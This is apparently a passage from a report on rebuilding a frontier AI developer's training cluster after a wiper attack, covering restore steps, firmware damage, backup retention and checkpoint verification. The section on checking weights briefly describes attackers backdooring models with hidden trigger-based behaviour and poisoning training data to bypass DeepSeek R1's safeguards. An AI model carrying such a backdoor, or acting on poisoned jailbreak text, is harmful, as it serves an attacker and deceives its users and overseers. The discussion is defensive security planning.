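Other engineers can rebuild the storage in the meantime. The example developer might have about 2,000 storage servers, assuming the same ratio of storage servers to accelerators as DeepSeek. Staff need to restore the file system's record of where each piece of a file is stored before they can load the checkpoint and the next portion of training data.

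Storage can also pass its tests and then fail in use. Operators reopened the British supercomputer ARCHER2 at noon on 12 June 2023, after reinstalling its software. At 12:55, a faulty storage component made one of its file systems unavailable for about four and a half hours, according to the *ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Barrass, Beech-Brandt and colleagues, 2023).

### From the scheduler to the full training job

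Engineers restore the scheduler's settings and its list of machines, but at first let it use only servers that have passed their checks. They also restore the container images, which hold the training program and everything it needs to run, from the software saved with the protected checkpoint.

A job that works on ten servers may fail on ten thousand. *ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* notes that users who tried the new software on a small test system found no problems but could not test at full scale. *Minimizing Downtime for Node Upgrades on Shasta systems and beyond* (2024), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends upgrading one compute server first, then a larger group for performance tests, and then the rest. The example developer could run its test jobs on 1 server, then 16, 500, 4,000 and finally all of them. If a job works on 500 servers but fails on 4,000, engineers have far fewer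 possible causes to consider.

| Step | What must exist in a protected copy | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Management network | Switch settings, address plan, wiring plan | Engineers can't reach the controllers |
| Management controllers | Their software, passwords and a list of hardware addresses | A controller refuses logins or can't switch its server on |
| Firmware | Signed files for every component, approved versions and settings | The server stops before it requests an operating system |
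| Operating system | The finished image and the installation server's settings | Servers restart repeatedly or install to the wrong disk |
| Fabric | Switch settings, the fabric manager and its wiring plan | Switches are missing, or links repeatedly drop and return |
| Storage | File-system records and settings, keys, checkpoint and data | Files are missing, or reads stall under load |
| Scheduler | Settings, server list and job accounts | Healthy servers stay marked as unavailable |
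| Container images | The exact images and their digital fingerprints | Jobs stop at once with missing or mismatched software |
| Test jobs | The tests and their results from before the attack | Jobs hang, crash or run slowly |
| Full training job | Launch settings and the order of the data | Speed or the model's loss differs from the old record |

Without records of normal performance, engineers can't tell whether the rebuilt cluster is slow. Imbue found that the pattern of a slowdown often pointed to its cause. Performance records are easy to leave out of a backup because jobs can start without them.

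| Training speed compared with normal | Usual cause at Imbue |
|---|---|
| Below 10% from the start | A dead switch high in the fabric, or a fault between an accelerator and its network card |
| About 30% from the start | One server with the wrong setting for direct transfers between accelerators and the network |
| 60–80% from the start | Faulty network links |
| Frequent dips to about 70% | Overheating or a failing power supply |

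### Checks before a server rejoins training

Training jobs need thousands of servers to finish each step together, so one slow server delays the rest, whereas in ordinary computing it would delay only its own work. Meta therefore runs three separate verification tasks on its servers, and its maintenance software can keep a machine out of production until it has the correct upgrades.

Even careful checks are insufficient because there are so many servers. If one in 10,000 servers is bad but passes the checks, a job on 12,500 servers has a 71% chance of including at least one bad server.

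Imbue's quick checks gave each server a simple pass or fail. They confirmed that:

- all eight accelerators were present, with memory error correction on and no errors recorded
- the connections between the accelerators, and from them to the network cards, ran at full width and speed
- the firmware and drivers were the right versions
- the disks responded and were no more than 95% full
- a container could start and use the accelerators
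- the system log contained only messages that engineers recognised.

Imbue then ran longer tests, including one that sent data through the network cards for about 15 minutes to catch links that failed intermittently. Another ran a job across several machines to check for stalls, which could take 12 to 24 hours to appear. Imbue normally saved this test for new or suspect servers. After an attack every server is suspect, but the developer can test them all at the same time in small groups.

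A server can also produce wrong answers without reporting an error. An and colleagues encountered calculation and memory errors that error correction missed, some of which made a model's loss rise sharply or stopped the model from learning. The checks should therefore include a calculation with a known answer, repeated on every accelerator. Speed tests would not reveal an intruder's software, so engineers should also compare the installed system's digital fingerprint with the approved one before the server gets any credentials for the training job.

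If a large job still fails, engineers can find the faulty server by splitting the cluster into groups twice, in different ways, and running a job on each group. Imbue did this with 48 machines, first as six groups of eight and then as eight groups of six, so that no two machines shared a group both times. The example developer could likewise run 100 jobs of 125 servers at once, then 125 jobs of 100. If one job fails in each round, the faulty server is the only one that was in both. Three faulty servers could leave as many as nine candidates, which is few enough to test individually.

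### Why damaged firmware is worse than erased disks

A server with an erased disk can still start, request a new operating system and install it. If its firmware is damaged, it may fail before the installation begins. Engineers can often rewrite the firmware through the management controller, but if the controller is damaged as well, they cannot access the server remotely.

| Damage | Likely repair | Needs a technician? |
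|---|---|---|
| Erased disks | Reinstall over the network | No |
| Damaged server firmware, working controller | Rewrite it through the controller | Usually not |
| Damaged controller firmware | Start from a spare copy on the board, if there is one; otherwise reprogram or replace the chip | Often |
| Permanently disabled component | Replace the part or the motherboard | Yes |

#### What a controller flaw could do

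An attacker could cause all four kinds of damage by exploiting a flaw disclosed in 2025. The flaw affected controller software made by AMI, which is present in millions of devices from manufacturers including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia, according to SecurityWeek. The security company Eclypsium confirmed that servers from four manufacturers were vulnerable. An attacker could take control of a server remotely, alter its firmware and permanently disable parts of its motherboard. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government cybersecurity catalogue, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

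AMI fixed the flaw, but each server manufacturer then had to pass the fix on to its customers. A developer should install such fixes promptly and let only a few clean machines reach the management network. It should also update its protected copy of the firmware each time, because rebuilding from an old copy would put the flaw back on every server.

Altered firmware is harder to detect than missing firmware, because a compromised controller could display the correct version number. Many recent servers have a separate chip that verifies the firmware's digital signature at startup, and the developer should rely on that check where it can. Otherwise, it may have to read the firmware directly from its chips on a sample of servers and rewrite the firmware on all of them.

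#### Viasat (2022)

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network. According to Viasat's account of the attack, they reached the network's management system through a misconfigured remote-access device, then sent legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory.

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days, but this did not reconnect customers whose modems no longer worked. The EU's cybersecurity agency counted at least 27,000 affected devices, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, and 5,800 German wind turbines remained offline for several weeks.

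Viasat found no damage to the modems' electronics and said a factory reset would fully restore them. It still shipped nearly 30,000 new modems because this was the most efficient way to reconnect customers it could not help with an over-the-air update. The modems were scattered across Europe, and Viasat dealt with most of their owners only through distributors.

An AI developer would have one advantage over Viasat, because its servers are in a few buildings with technicians on site. But Viasat could replace its modems because they were cheap and available quickly in the tens of thousands. A developer can't keep thousands of spare AI servers in a warehouse, so it would have to repair most of its machines, even if each repair was slow.

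### If 5% of servers need hands-on repair

Suppose an attack leaves 5% of the example developer's servers, or 625, beyond remote repair. Imbue's servers weighed about 90 kilograms, and reseating an accelerator meant sliding one out of its rack and removing the cables above the accelerators. It is therefore reasonable to assume that each repair takes two technicians two hours. If the developer brings in ten extra pairs who each work ten hours a day, they can repair 50 servers a day:

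625 × 2 ÷ (10 × 10) = 12.5 days

| Servers that need hands-on repair | With 10 pairs | With 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 125 (1%) | 2.5 days | 1 day |
| 625 (5%) | 12.5 days | 5 days |
| 3,125 (25%) | 63 days | 25 days |
| 12,500 (100%) | 250 days | 100 days |

The developer needs extra technicians because its usual ones would already be busy. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of machines in a new cluster break every week, which would be 375 of the example developer's servers. Ten pairs of technicians can repair 350 a week, so they could not keep up with ordinary breakdowns, let alone clear a backlog.

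The developer can start training before technicians have repaired every server. Leaving the whole cluster idle for 12.5 days would waste $60 million of compute. Starting with the 11,875 working servers and adding the others as technicians fix them would waste only about $1.5 million.

This works only if engineers can combine servers freely. Training software often spreads each copy of a model across a fixed group of servers. If the groups have 16 servers each and the broken ones are scattered at random, only 44% of the groups are intact, so engineers need to fill the gaps with servers from other groups. Imbue could use almost any working subset of its machines because its fabric connected all of them closely. Imbue also recommends having 10–20% more machines than a run needs, but for the example developer even 10% would add $48 million to the cost of the run, much more than running a little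 slower for two weeks would cost.

A shortage of spare parts would lengthen the repairs. If 125 of the 625 servers needed a new motherboard and the developer had only 25 in stock, the other 100 would stay down until a delivery arrived. A three-week wait would cost about $0.8 million in lost compute, which is tolerable. If an attack ruined every motherboard, the same shortage would stop training altogether, and recovery would depend on how fast the manufacturer could make 12,500 new ones.

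### How long the rebuild would take

Several large computing centres have published times for comparable work, though none of them had to recover from a wiper.

| Case | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 100,000 accelerators | From the first rack's arrival to the start of training | 19 days |
| ARCHER2, 5,860 servers, 2023 | Planned reinstallation of all system software | 24 days |
| Māui, 2023 | Planned system upgrade | 7–10 days expected |
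| ARCHER, 2020 | Clean-up after an intrusion | 10 days |

xAI's Colossus is the only one of these at the example developer's scale. NVIDIA, which supplied the hardware, reported the 19 days in a press release without stating how many accelerators were running when training began. The figure includes physical installation, which a wiped cluster wouldn't need, but excludes any software preparation engineers did before the first rack arrived. The whole project took 122 days.

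ARCHER2's website describes its 2023 outage as a complete reinstallation, followed by restoring local settings such as those for the scheduler and logins. EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that runs the machine, says it has 5,860 servers, less than half as many as the example developer. The reinstallation still took longer than Colossus, which suggests that the number of servers matters less than the complexity of the change. ARCHER2 was moving to much newer software, whereas a developer would restore a combination that had worked the day before. But ARCHER2's operators had planned the work with the manufacturer in advance, and they didn't have to restore users' data.

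Upgrades can go much faster than this. NeSI's *Maui major maintenance upgrade* (2023) told users of a New Zealand supercomputer to expect an outage of 7 to 10 days, but an update two days after work began already offered help to returning users. At Los Alamos, an upgrade and its tests barely fit into one working day when all went well, and a seriously flawed upgrade could take weeks.

The ARCHER case, unlike the upgrades, shows how long it can take to make a compromised machine trustworthy again. In May 2020, intruders compromised ARCHER, the predecessor of ARCHER2, along with other academic computers across Europe. Staff kept it offline from 11 to 21 May while they replaced all passwords and keys, returned local file systems to an earlier state and scanned the others, according to *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). The report mentions no wiped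 servers, so the ten days did not include rebuilding any. When ARCHER returned, the Leibniz supercomputing centre in Germany still had no date for reopening, Duo reported.

The estimate below starts at the end of day 2, when the example developer's targets call for working accounts, administration systems and code. The durations are judgements informed by these cases, and they rest on the following assumptions:

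- Every item in the table of protected copies exists and works, except in the difficult case, where some settings and wiring records are missing.
- The attacker erased disks and settings but left firmware that engineers can repair remotely on at least 95% of servers.
- Training can start without the remaining servers.
- Engineers work in shifts around the clock and have 20 installation servers.
- Power and cooling work normally.
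- Investigators collect their evidence without holding up the rebuild.

| Work | Favourable | Central | Difficult | Would more people or machines help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management network and controllers | 0.5 days | 1 day | 3 days | Partly |
| Firmware | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Yes, if the controllers work |
| Operating systems | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Fabric, with storage rebuilt alongside | 1 | 3 | 8 | Only up to a point |
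| Scheduler and container images | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Little |
| Test jobs | 1 | 2 | 5 | Little, because some faults take a day to appear |
| Loading the checkpoint and starting the full job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Little |
| **Total** | **4.5 days** | **9 days** | **24 days** | |

Including the first two days, training would resume on day 11 in the central case, between day 6 and day 7 in the favourable case, and on day 26 in the difficult case. The central estimate is one day over the ten-day RTO. The developer could save that day by restoring the management network while other staff repair the office identity system, provided the cluster has its own administrator accounts.

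Installing all the operating systems instantly would save only one day out of 11. The fabric and the test jobs together take five days, so an accurate wiring plan and tests automated in advance would help more than additional installation servers.

This estimate would not hold if firmware damage were widespread. If a quarter of the servers needed a technician, the developer could start training on the rest after about 11 days, but would run at reduced speed for weeks. If every server needed one, even 25 pairs of technicians would take more than three months to repair them.

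### Owned, rented and divided clusters

A developer that owns its cluster controls every step of the rebuild but also has to find the people to do it. In practice it shares the work with partners. Imbue's engineers installed the software and diagnosed faults, the data centre's staff cleaned and replaced network parts, and Dell retested broken servers and supplied firmware fixes. Each of these partners would need safe access to the cluster after an attack, so the developer should arrange that access beforehand.

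If a developer rents its machines, the provider handles hardware problems, and it usually has more technicians and spare parts. If an attacker has wiped only the developer's rented machines, the provider may be able to supply fresh ones within hours. The developer still has to rebuild its own software. In Google Cloud's tutorial *Use FSDP to fine-tune Llama 4 on an A4 Slurm cluster*, the customer creates the machine image and sets up the scheduler, shared storage and fast network. If the only copy of that image is in the rented account, an attacker can delete it along with the machines.

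| | Owned cluster | Rented from one provider | Several providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repairs hardware and firmware | The developer, data-centre staff and manufacturers | The provider | Each provider, for its own machines |
| Who rebuilds the training software | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer, separately for each system |
| Who holds the images | The developer | The provider has standard ones; the developer must keep its own | The developer, in a version for each provider |
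| What can take over | Unaffected servers, or whatever it can rent | The provider's spare machines, if it has any | The other clusters |
| Main weakness | Too few technicians and parts | An attack on the provider or the customer's account | Different hardware and linked accounts |

Renting also creates risks that owning doesn't. An attacker with access to the developer's cloud account might cancel the developer's reservation as well as wipe its servers, and another customer could then take the accelerators. If the attack hits the provider, the developer has to wait its turn with the other affected customers. The contract should therefore require a delay before any cancellation takes effect, and state how quickly the provider must replace wiped machines and which customers it will help first.

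Some companies already use more than one kind of cluster. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a hybrid cloud, which combines a cloud service with a company's own machines. A hybrid cloud protects against an attack only if different administrators control the two parts.

A smaller second cluster could keep the run going slowly. Suppose the example developer normally runs experiments on 20,000 compatible accelerators at another provider. If it needs two days to move the run there and the main cluster returns on day 11, the second cluster has nine days to train at about a fifth of the normal speed. It would complete as much training as the main cluster does in 1.8 days, worth $8.6 million at the main cluster's rate, but the experiments would have to stop. If the accelerators were a different make, engineers might spend most of the nine days adapting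 the software.

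## Choosing a clean restore point and rehearsing the recovery

While engineers rebuild the example developer's cluster, someone has to choose which backups to load onto it. Restoring the newest backups means repeating the least work, but they may contain the attacker's tools or changes if the attacker spent weeks in the network before striking.

### An attack that began two months earlier

*MythicRatatoskr*, by the security company ESET, describes how hackers spent 63 days inside a Ukrainian grain logistics company before they began destroying its data. An espionage group known as UAC-0099 broke in on 16 July 2025 with a malicious email attachment. The next day the attackers installed a previously unknown backdoor, a program that gives outsiders continuing access, and they later put copies on other machines. UAC-0099 handed its access to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group widely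 blamed for NotPetya. Sandworm began wiping data on 17 September.

Sandworm distributed SDelete, a legitimate Microsoft tool for erasing files, through Active Directory's Group Policy, which applies settings to many computers at once. Directory backups include these policies, so restoring a backup could also restore a malicious policy. Recovery staff should review the policies before connecting any other computers.

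The attackers may not have planned the delay. *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the backdoor could steal files and take screenshots, so the attackers may have spent the time spying or arranging the handover. Nobody has published the extent of the losses, according to *Хакеры проникли в украинскую компанию и выждали два месяца* (Antipov, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the company's backups helped.

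*Inside a Sandworm Attack* (Cherepanov, 2026) reports that ESET investigated more than ten destructive Sandworm incidents in 2025. Dwell times vary widely between attacks. NotPetya struck Maersk five days after the infected update reached its server, while Ukraine's security service said the intruders who disabled Kyivstar had been inside for about seven months.

### How long to keep copies

A developer has a backup from before an intrusion only if it keeps copies for longer than the attacker's dwell time. If the grain company had kept daily copies for 60 days, the oldest one on the day of the attack would have dated from 19 July, three days after the break-in. The 60-day lock suggested for the example developer's checkpoints would therefore have been slightly too short to preserve a clean copy of the software in this attack.

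If staff make a copy every week, the last one before a break-in may be almost a week older than it. To be sure of having a clean copy, the developer must keep each one for at least the dwell time plus the interval between copies. With weekly copies and a dwell time of 63 days, that is 70 days.

The developer could lock most daily copies for 60 days, every seventh copy for 26 weeks, and every thirtieth for 360 days, since keeping every daily copy for a year would be wasteful.

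| Copies | Locked for | Longest dwell time covered | Attack within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 60 days | 59 days | Maersk, 5 days |
| Weekly | 26 weeks | 25 weeks | Grain company, 63 days |
| Monthly | 360 days | 330 days | Kyivstar, about 7 months |

Suppose a full set of the developer's software, settings and directory backups takes up five terabytes. This schedule would store about 88 sets at once. At $20 per terabyte per month, that would cost $8,800 a month, compared with $36,000 for 360 daily sets. But after a seven-month intrusion, the newest clean copy might be a month older than the break-in.

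An intruder can wait for any backup lock to expire, although a longer stay gives staff more chances to notice. The developer should therefore also keep the original installation files for its software, so that it can rebuild from them if every backup is suspect. As soon as staff discover an attack, they should extend the locks on the oldest backups, because investigators may need weeks to determine when the intrusion began.

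Investigators also need logs that the intruder could not erase. ESET could date the first malicious task at the grain company to 06:59 on 16 July because it had data from the affected machine. The developer should send its logs to locked storage and keep them for as long as it keeps its oldest backups.

### Different restore points for different files

The developer doesn't have to restore everything from the same date. If an intruder enters on day 40 and attacks on day 60, as in the earlier example, engineers should use software from day 39 or earlier. Using a checkpoint that old would discard about 20 days of training, worth $96 million. Weights are numbers rather than programs, so engineers can use the newest checkpoint if they are satisfied that nobody has altered it.

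Training software often saves checkpoints in Python's pickle format, which can hold code that runs when someone opens the file. Engineers should open such files only on an isolated machine, then copy the numbers into a format that cannot hold code.

Restoring clean software doesn't keep the attacker out, because an image from day 39 still has whatever weakness the intruder exploited on day 40. In ITWeb's *Traditional recovery approaches no longer enough* (2026), James Blake of the backup company Cohesity argued that simply restoring the last good snapshot is likely to lead to further attacks. Cohesity profits from such warnings, but this one is sound. Staff need to fix the weakness and remove the attacker's access before reconnecting the restored systems.

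### Checking weights, data and code

An attacker could alter a model before wiping the cluster, so that the developer restores the altered version. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A developer can check for both in several ways, but each method can miss some kinds of tampering.

#### Hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The developer calculates a hash when it creates each file and stores the hash where an attacker cannot change it. After restoring the file, staff calculate the hash again and compare the two to check that the file has not changed.

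This takes very little time or storage. If the example developer's 12,500 servers share the work, each processes about 1.1 gigabytes of a 14-terabyte checkpoint, which takes a few seconds. The hashes of all 300,000 files fill about ten megabytes, and a single hash of that list is short enough to print.

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but it can't reveal earlier tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Hashes of the training files would not have exposed it, because the text was already malicious when DeepSeek collected it. Similarly, an intruder who controls a training job could alter the weights just before the software calculates their hash.

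#### Signed training records

The training software can also record each step, including the model's loss, the version of the code and the job's place in the training data. When it saves a checkpoint, it adds the checkpoint's hash to the record. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or change a record without leaving a mismatch. A hardware security module outside the cluster signs each record, and the developer keeps it in locked storage. A 100-day run with one step every ten seconds would produce 864,000 records, which would fill less than a gigabyte at 1,000 bytes each.

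The signature confirms only that the module signed the record. An intruder who controls the training software could send the module invented figures to sign. Even accurate records don't show whether a document is malicious. But if staff later identify a poisoned document, they can look up the first step that used it and return to the last checkpoint before that step.

#### Re-running part of the training

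Engineers can test the records by repeating part of the training. They load a saved checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. The weights may not match exactly, because accelerators can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Engineers can run the same stretch twice to learn how much the results normally differ. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a similar check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model, but other researchers later found ways to fool it.

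Re-running all 20 days of the suspected intrusion would cost the example developer $96 million, as much as discarding them. If the attacker had tampered on just one day, re-running a day chosen at random would cost $4.8 million and have only a 5% chance of picking that day.

Re-running short stretches throughout the training makes more sense. Repeating 15 minutes of each day's training would use about 1% of the compute and cost $50,000 a day. This would quickly catch an attacker who altered every step, but would have only about a 1% chance of catching one brief change. It would also miss poisoned data, because re-running the training on the same data would reproduce the same behaviour.

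A developer that restores a day-old checkpoint has to repeat that day of training anyway, so comparing the model's loss during the repeated day with the log from before the attack takes almost no extra work.

#### Repeating evaluations

Staff can also rerun the pre-attack tests on the restored model and compare its answers. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect this way. Subversion can be much harder to find, because an attacker can train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger. The attacker could require two triggers at once, including one the developer's tests are unlikely to contain, such as a particular company's name. If the model already had this hidden behaviour when first tested, its scores before and after the attack would match.

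Banerjee and Aarne also recommend examining the weights for malicious patterns and monitoring the model during use, since a developer may never be certain that the model is clean. They consider all of these defences underdeveloped. After an attack, the developer should check the hashes first, because this is quick and detects any change made to the backups after staff recorded the hashes.

### How much checking is worth the delay

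Hale (2026) writes in *Businesses are putting themselves at risk of cyberattacks*, published in November, that companies put themselves at risk by recovering too fast. The article is probably based on Cohesity's annual resilience report, released seven weeks earlier. For that report, the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,200 IT and security decision-makers.

*Recovery Took Twice As Long As Planned. Nobody Priced For That* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 76% of survey respondents said they put speed ahead of certainty that restored systems were clean. After an attack, 68% did not always check their identity systems for signs that the attacker still had access. Only 39% used an independent forensic review before reconnecting systems.

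These answers describe priorities and habits, but do not show how many companies suffered a second attack because they rushed recovery. Cohesity also sells products for cleaner recoveries, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The same survey suggests that recoveries are slower than companies expect. About three-quarters of organisations that had suffered a serious attack and a business interruption missed their RTO. On average, recovery took nearly twice as long as planned. According to *Most Firms Unable to Recover Quickly from Ransomware* (Mascellino, 2026), the incident-response company Fenix24 found that only four of more than 800 clients came close to their targets of 24 to 48 hours. Companies that need Fenix24's help may be worse prepared than most, but the gap is still large enough to take seriously.

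For the example developer, keeping the cluster idle for one more day of checks costs about $4.8 million, while a second ten-day outage would cost about $48 million. An extra day is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a second outage by more than ten percentage points, which is probably true of the first day of checks but not of the tenth.

A developer can often resume a training run while investigators are still examining the checkpoint, once engineers have rebuilt the cluster and isolated it from other networks. If the investigators find tampering, the developer has to discard the new work, but the accelerators would have cost just as much standing idle.

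Customer service needs more caution because a subverted model could harm its users. Staff should not reconnect the model to customers until its weights match the hashes recorded at release.

### Rehearsals

The simplest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which managers and engineers talk through an imaginary attack. It can expose disagreements about who may disconnect a cloud provider or declare a backup clean. SIFMA, the securities trade association, runs exercises called Quantum Dawn, in which many financial firms respond to the same simulated crisis.

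Staff need a technical drill to find out whether a backup works, because a tabletop exercise can't test that. In the drill, they restore real copies in an isolated recovery environment. Cohesity recommends these drills as well as a full-scale exercise once a year.

Since 2006, Google has also tested its live systems by deliberately causing failures over several days each year, in a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described one test in 2012 in which a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators without its usual approvers. Staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. Testing the generators alone would not have revealed this.

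The example developer could use the following schedule. The frequencies are judgements, and the costs include only accelerator time.

| Exercise | How often | What staff do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Every three months | Talk through an attack and call key holders on their personal phones | None |
| Checkpoint restoration | Monthly | Decrypt a backup, check its hashes and train on 125 servers for 12 hours | $24,000 |
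| Partial rebuild | Twice a year | Wipe 125 servers and rebuild them over nine days | $432,000 |
| Full rebuild | When installing a cluster or replacing its system software | Install everything from protected copies | $43.2 million if it adds nine idle days |

Rehearsing a full rebuild in the middle of a training run would be almost as disruptive as the outage it is meant to shorten. A partial rebuild is more practical, but it won't reveal faults that appear only when thousands of servers work together. If engineers have to install a new cluster or replace its software anyway, they can rehearse the full rebuild with little extra work by installing from the protected copies.

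Cohesity suggests measuring how long staff take to find a clean restore point, what share of critical systems they restore, what RTO and RPO they achieve, and which missing approvals or dependencies delay them. An AI developer should also compare the restored model's loss with the loss recorded earlier, and time how long it takes to gather three key holders.

Some drills should begin with the main network switched off. *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that few organisations can reach their critical equipment right away when that network fails. The example developer should therefore time how long its engineers take to reach the cluster's management network by another route.

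### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

Confidence in a recovery plan is a poor guide to whether the plan works. Petri's *Most Organizations Fail to Fully Recover After Ransomware Attacks* reports that nearly 90% of security leaders surveyed by the backup company Veeam were confident of recovering quickly, but only about 28% of organisations fully recovered their data after ransomware. Tech Observer reported that such confidence often comes from having backup systems, policies or insurance.

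Some plans leave out essential steps. *Four in 800 recovered on time* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Fenix24 found 99.2% of its clients had no documented plan for rebuilding their identity systems. Disagreement among executives about what "full recovery" means is another warning sign, according to ITWeb's account of Veeam's findings. Accounts differ on whether Maersk's recovery took ten days or five weeks, so a developer should settle the definition beforehand.

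An auditor could also look for these signs:

- Nobody can say when staff last restored a complete system or how long it took.
- Every rehearsal succeeded and none led to a change in the plan.
- The same few experts take part each time, so nobody knows whether others could do the work.
- Staff can open the plan only by logging in to the company's network.

Backup software can also fail without anyone noticing. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab accidentally deleted its main database. Staff then discovered that the regular database backups had been failing because of mismatched software versions, and that the emails reporting the failures had never arrived. GitLab recovered most of its data only because an engineer happened to have copied the database about six hours earlier.

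## How long a frontier developer could be set back

The delay to a developer's next model depends on more than how quickly staff rebuild the cluster. They may also have to repeat training that the attack destroyed, though they may be able to do some training elsewhere in the meantime:

*setback = R + L/k − W*

*R* is the number of days before training restarts, and *L* is the number of days of training the developer must repeat. The repeated training runs at *k* times the original speed. *W* is the training done elsewhere during the outage, measured in days of the main cluster's work.

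Suppose attackers wipe the example developer's cluster on day 80 of its 100-day run, and training restarts 21 days later. This delay is almost twice the central estimate of 11 days, but shorter than the 26 days of the difficult case. It is a reasonable allowance for setbacks, since the companies in Cohesity's survey took nearly twice as long to recover as they had planned.

If the newest usable checkpoint is a week old, the setback is 21 + 7 = 28 days. If no checkpoint survives, it is 21 + 80 = 101 days, slightly longer than the whole run should have taken. If the developer can repeat the lost 80 days at twice the original speed, the setback falls to 21 + 40 = 61 days.

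The 61-day figure assumes that the developer returns to its normal speed for the last 20 days of the run. If it kept the extra machines to the end, the full 100-day run would take 50 days. The model would be ready 71 days after the attack instead of 20, a setback of 51 days.

Using twice as many accelerators to finish in half the time needn't raise the compute bill. At $2 per accelerator-hour, 200,000 accelerators for 40 days cost $384 million, the same as 100,000 for 80 days. The difficulty is finding another 100,000 accelerators at short notice.

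A surviving checkpoint can also be unusable if staff suspect that the attacker altered it. The table includes two cases in which the developer discards every checkpoint saved during the intrusion, which lasts 20 days in one case and 63 days in the other, as at the Ukrainian grain company.

| Newest checkpoint the developer can use | Days until training restarts | Days spent repeating training | Setback |
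|---|---|---|---|
| One day old | 21 | 1 | 22 days |
| One week old | 21 | 7 | 28 days |
| From before a 20-day intrusion | 21 | 20 | 41 days |
| From before a 63-day intrusion | 21 | 63 | 84 days |
| None | 21 | 80 | 101 days |
| None, with training repeated at double speed | 21 | 40 | 61 days |

After a long intrusion, a developer that cannot verify its checkpoints is not much better off than one that has lost them. Hashes and training records that help staff trust a recent checkpoint could save the example developer two months.

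Moving training to a second cluster of 20,000 accelerators would shorten a 28-day setback only to about 24 days. Assuming the move takes two days, that cluster could complete 3.8 days' worth of the main cluster's work during the outage. Researchers could also spend the outage planning a later model, but that would not get the delayed one finished sooner, so it doesn't count towards *W*.

### Evidence for the inputs

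The length of a training run limits how much training an attack can destroy, and 100 days is long by published standards. Meta's failure figures for Llama 3 cover 54 days of training, and DeepSeek reported pre-training its V3 model in less than two months. If an attack destroyed every checkpoint of a 54-day run that was four-fifths complete, the developer would lose 43 days of training and be set back 64 days. The largest developers rarely publish the length of their current runs, so outsiders can't tell whether 54 or 100 days is closer to present practice.

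#### How fast a lost run could be repeated

A developer's computing capacity grows while it trains a model, so it may have more accelerators for the second attempt. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Data Insights*, a collection of short analyses by the AI research group Epoch AI. If the example developer's stock of accelerators grew at those rates, it would have 36 to 47 per cent more of them on day 101 than on day 1. If it used the same share of the larger stock, it could repeat 80 days of training in 54 to 59 days, and the setback would be 76 to 80 days.

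The developer would need six to eight months of growth before it could repeat the run at double speed. To do so right away, it would have to borrow accelerators from its other work.

A frontier developer probably has enough chips to repeat the final training run of a model it has lost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the final training of released models with their total spending on research and development compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, the last two being Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

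Suppose the example run is the developer's only final run of the year and accounts for ten per cent of its research compute. The developer would use 100 million accelerator-days a year for research, or about 274,000 accelerators on average. If it moved 100,000 of them from other research for 40 days, it could repeat the lost training at double speed. The move would stop more than half of its other research during that time, and it would work only if the attack had not also reached those machines.

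These shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of many of the models. They also measured spending rather than calculations performed. Experiments usually leave accelerators idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

A developer could also try to rent replacement machines. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half, which leaves plenty of capacity elsewhere. However, other customers already use much of that capacity, and much of the rest would be unsuitable for a single large run.

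#### Why a second attempt may be easier

Denain and Wu argue that if most research compute goes toward finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. A developer repeating its own run would be in an even better position if it still had its records, because it would know which settings had worked and where the first run had gone wrong.

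Their evidence that followers save money by copying the leaders is inconclusive. Companies that copy would be expected to spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than the leaders do. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

The developer could also use any improvements it had discovered since the first run began. If these made training ten per cent more efficient, the full run would take 91 days instead of 100, and the setback after losing every checkpoint would fall from 101 days to 92. Or it could train for the full 100 days and get a better model than the one it lost.

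A developer that had already planned a successor might abandon the lost model and start the successor early. This makes more sense the faster models go out of date. Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025 that any frontier capability was likely to be widely available in less than a year. A delay of 101 days would use up more than a quarter of that lead, so a model designed to be ahead of its rivals might no longer be worth finishing in its original form.

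### Losing the finished models

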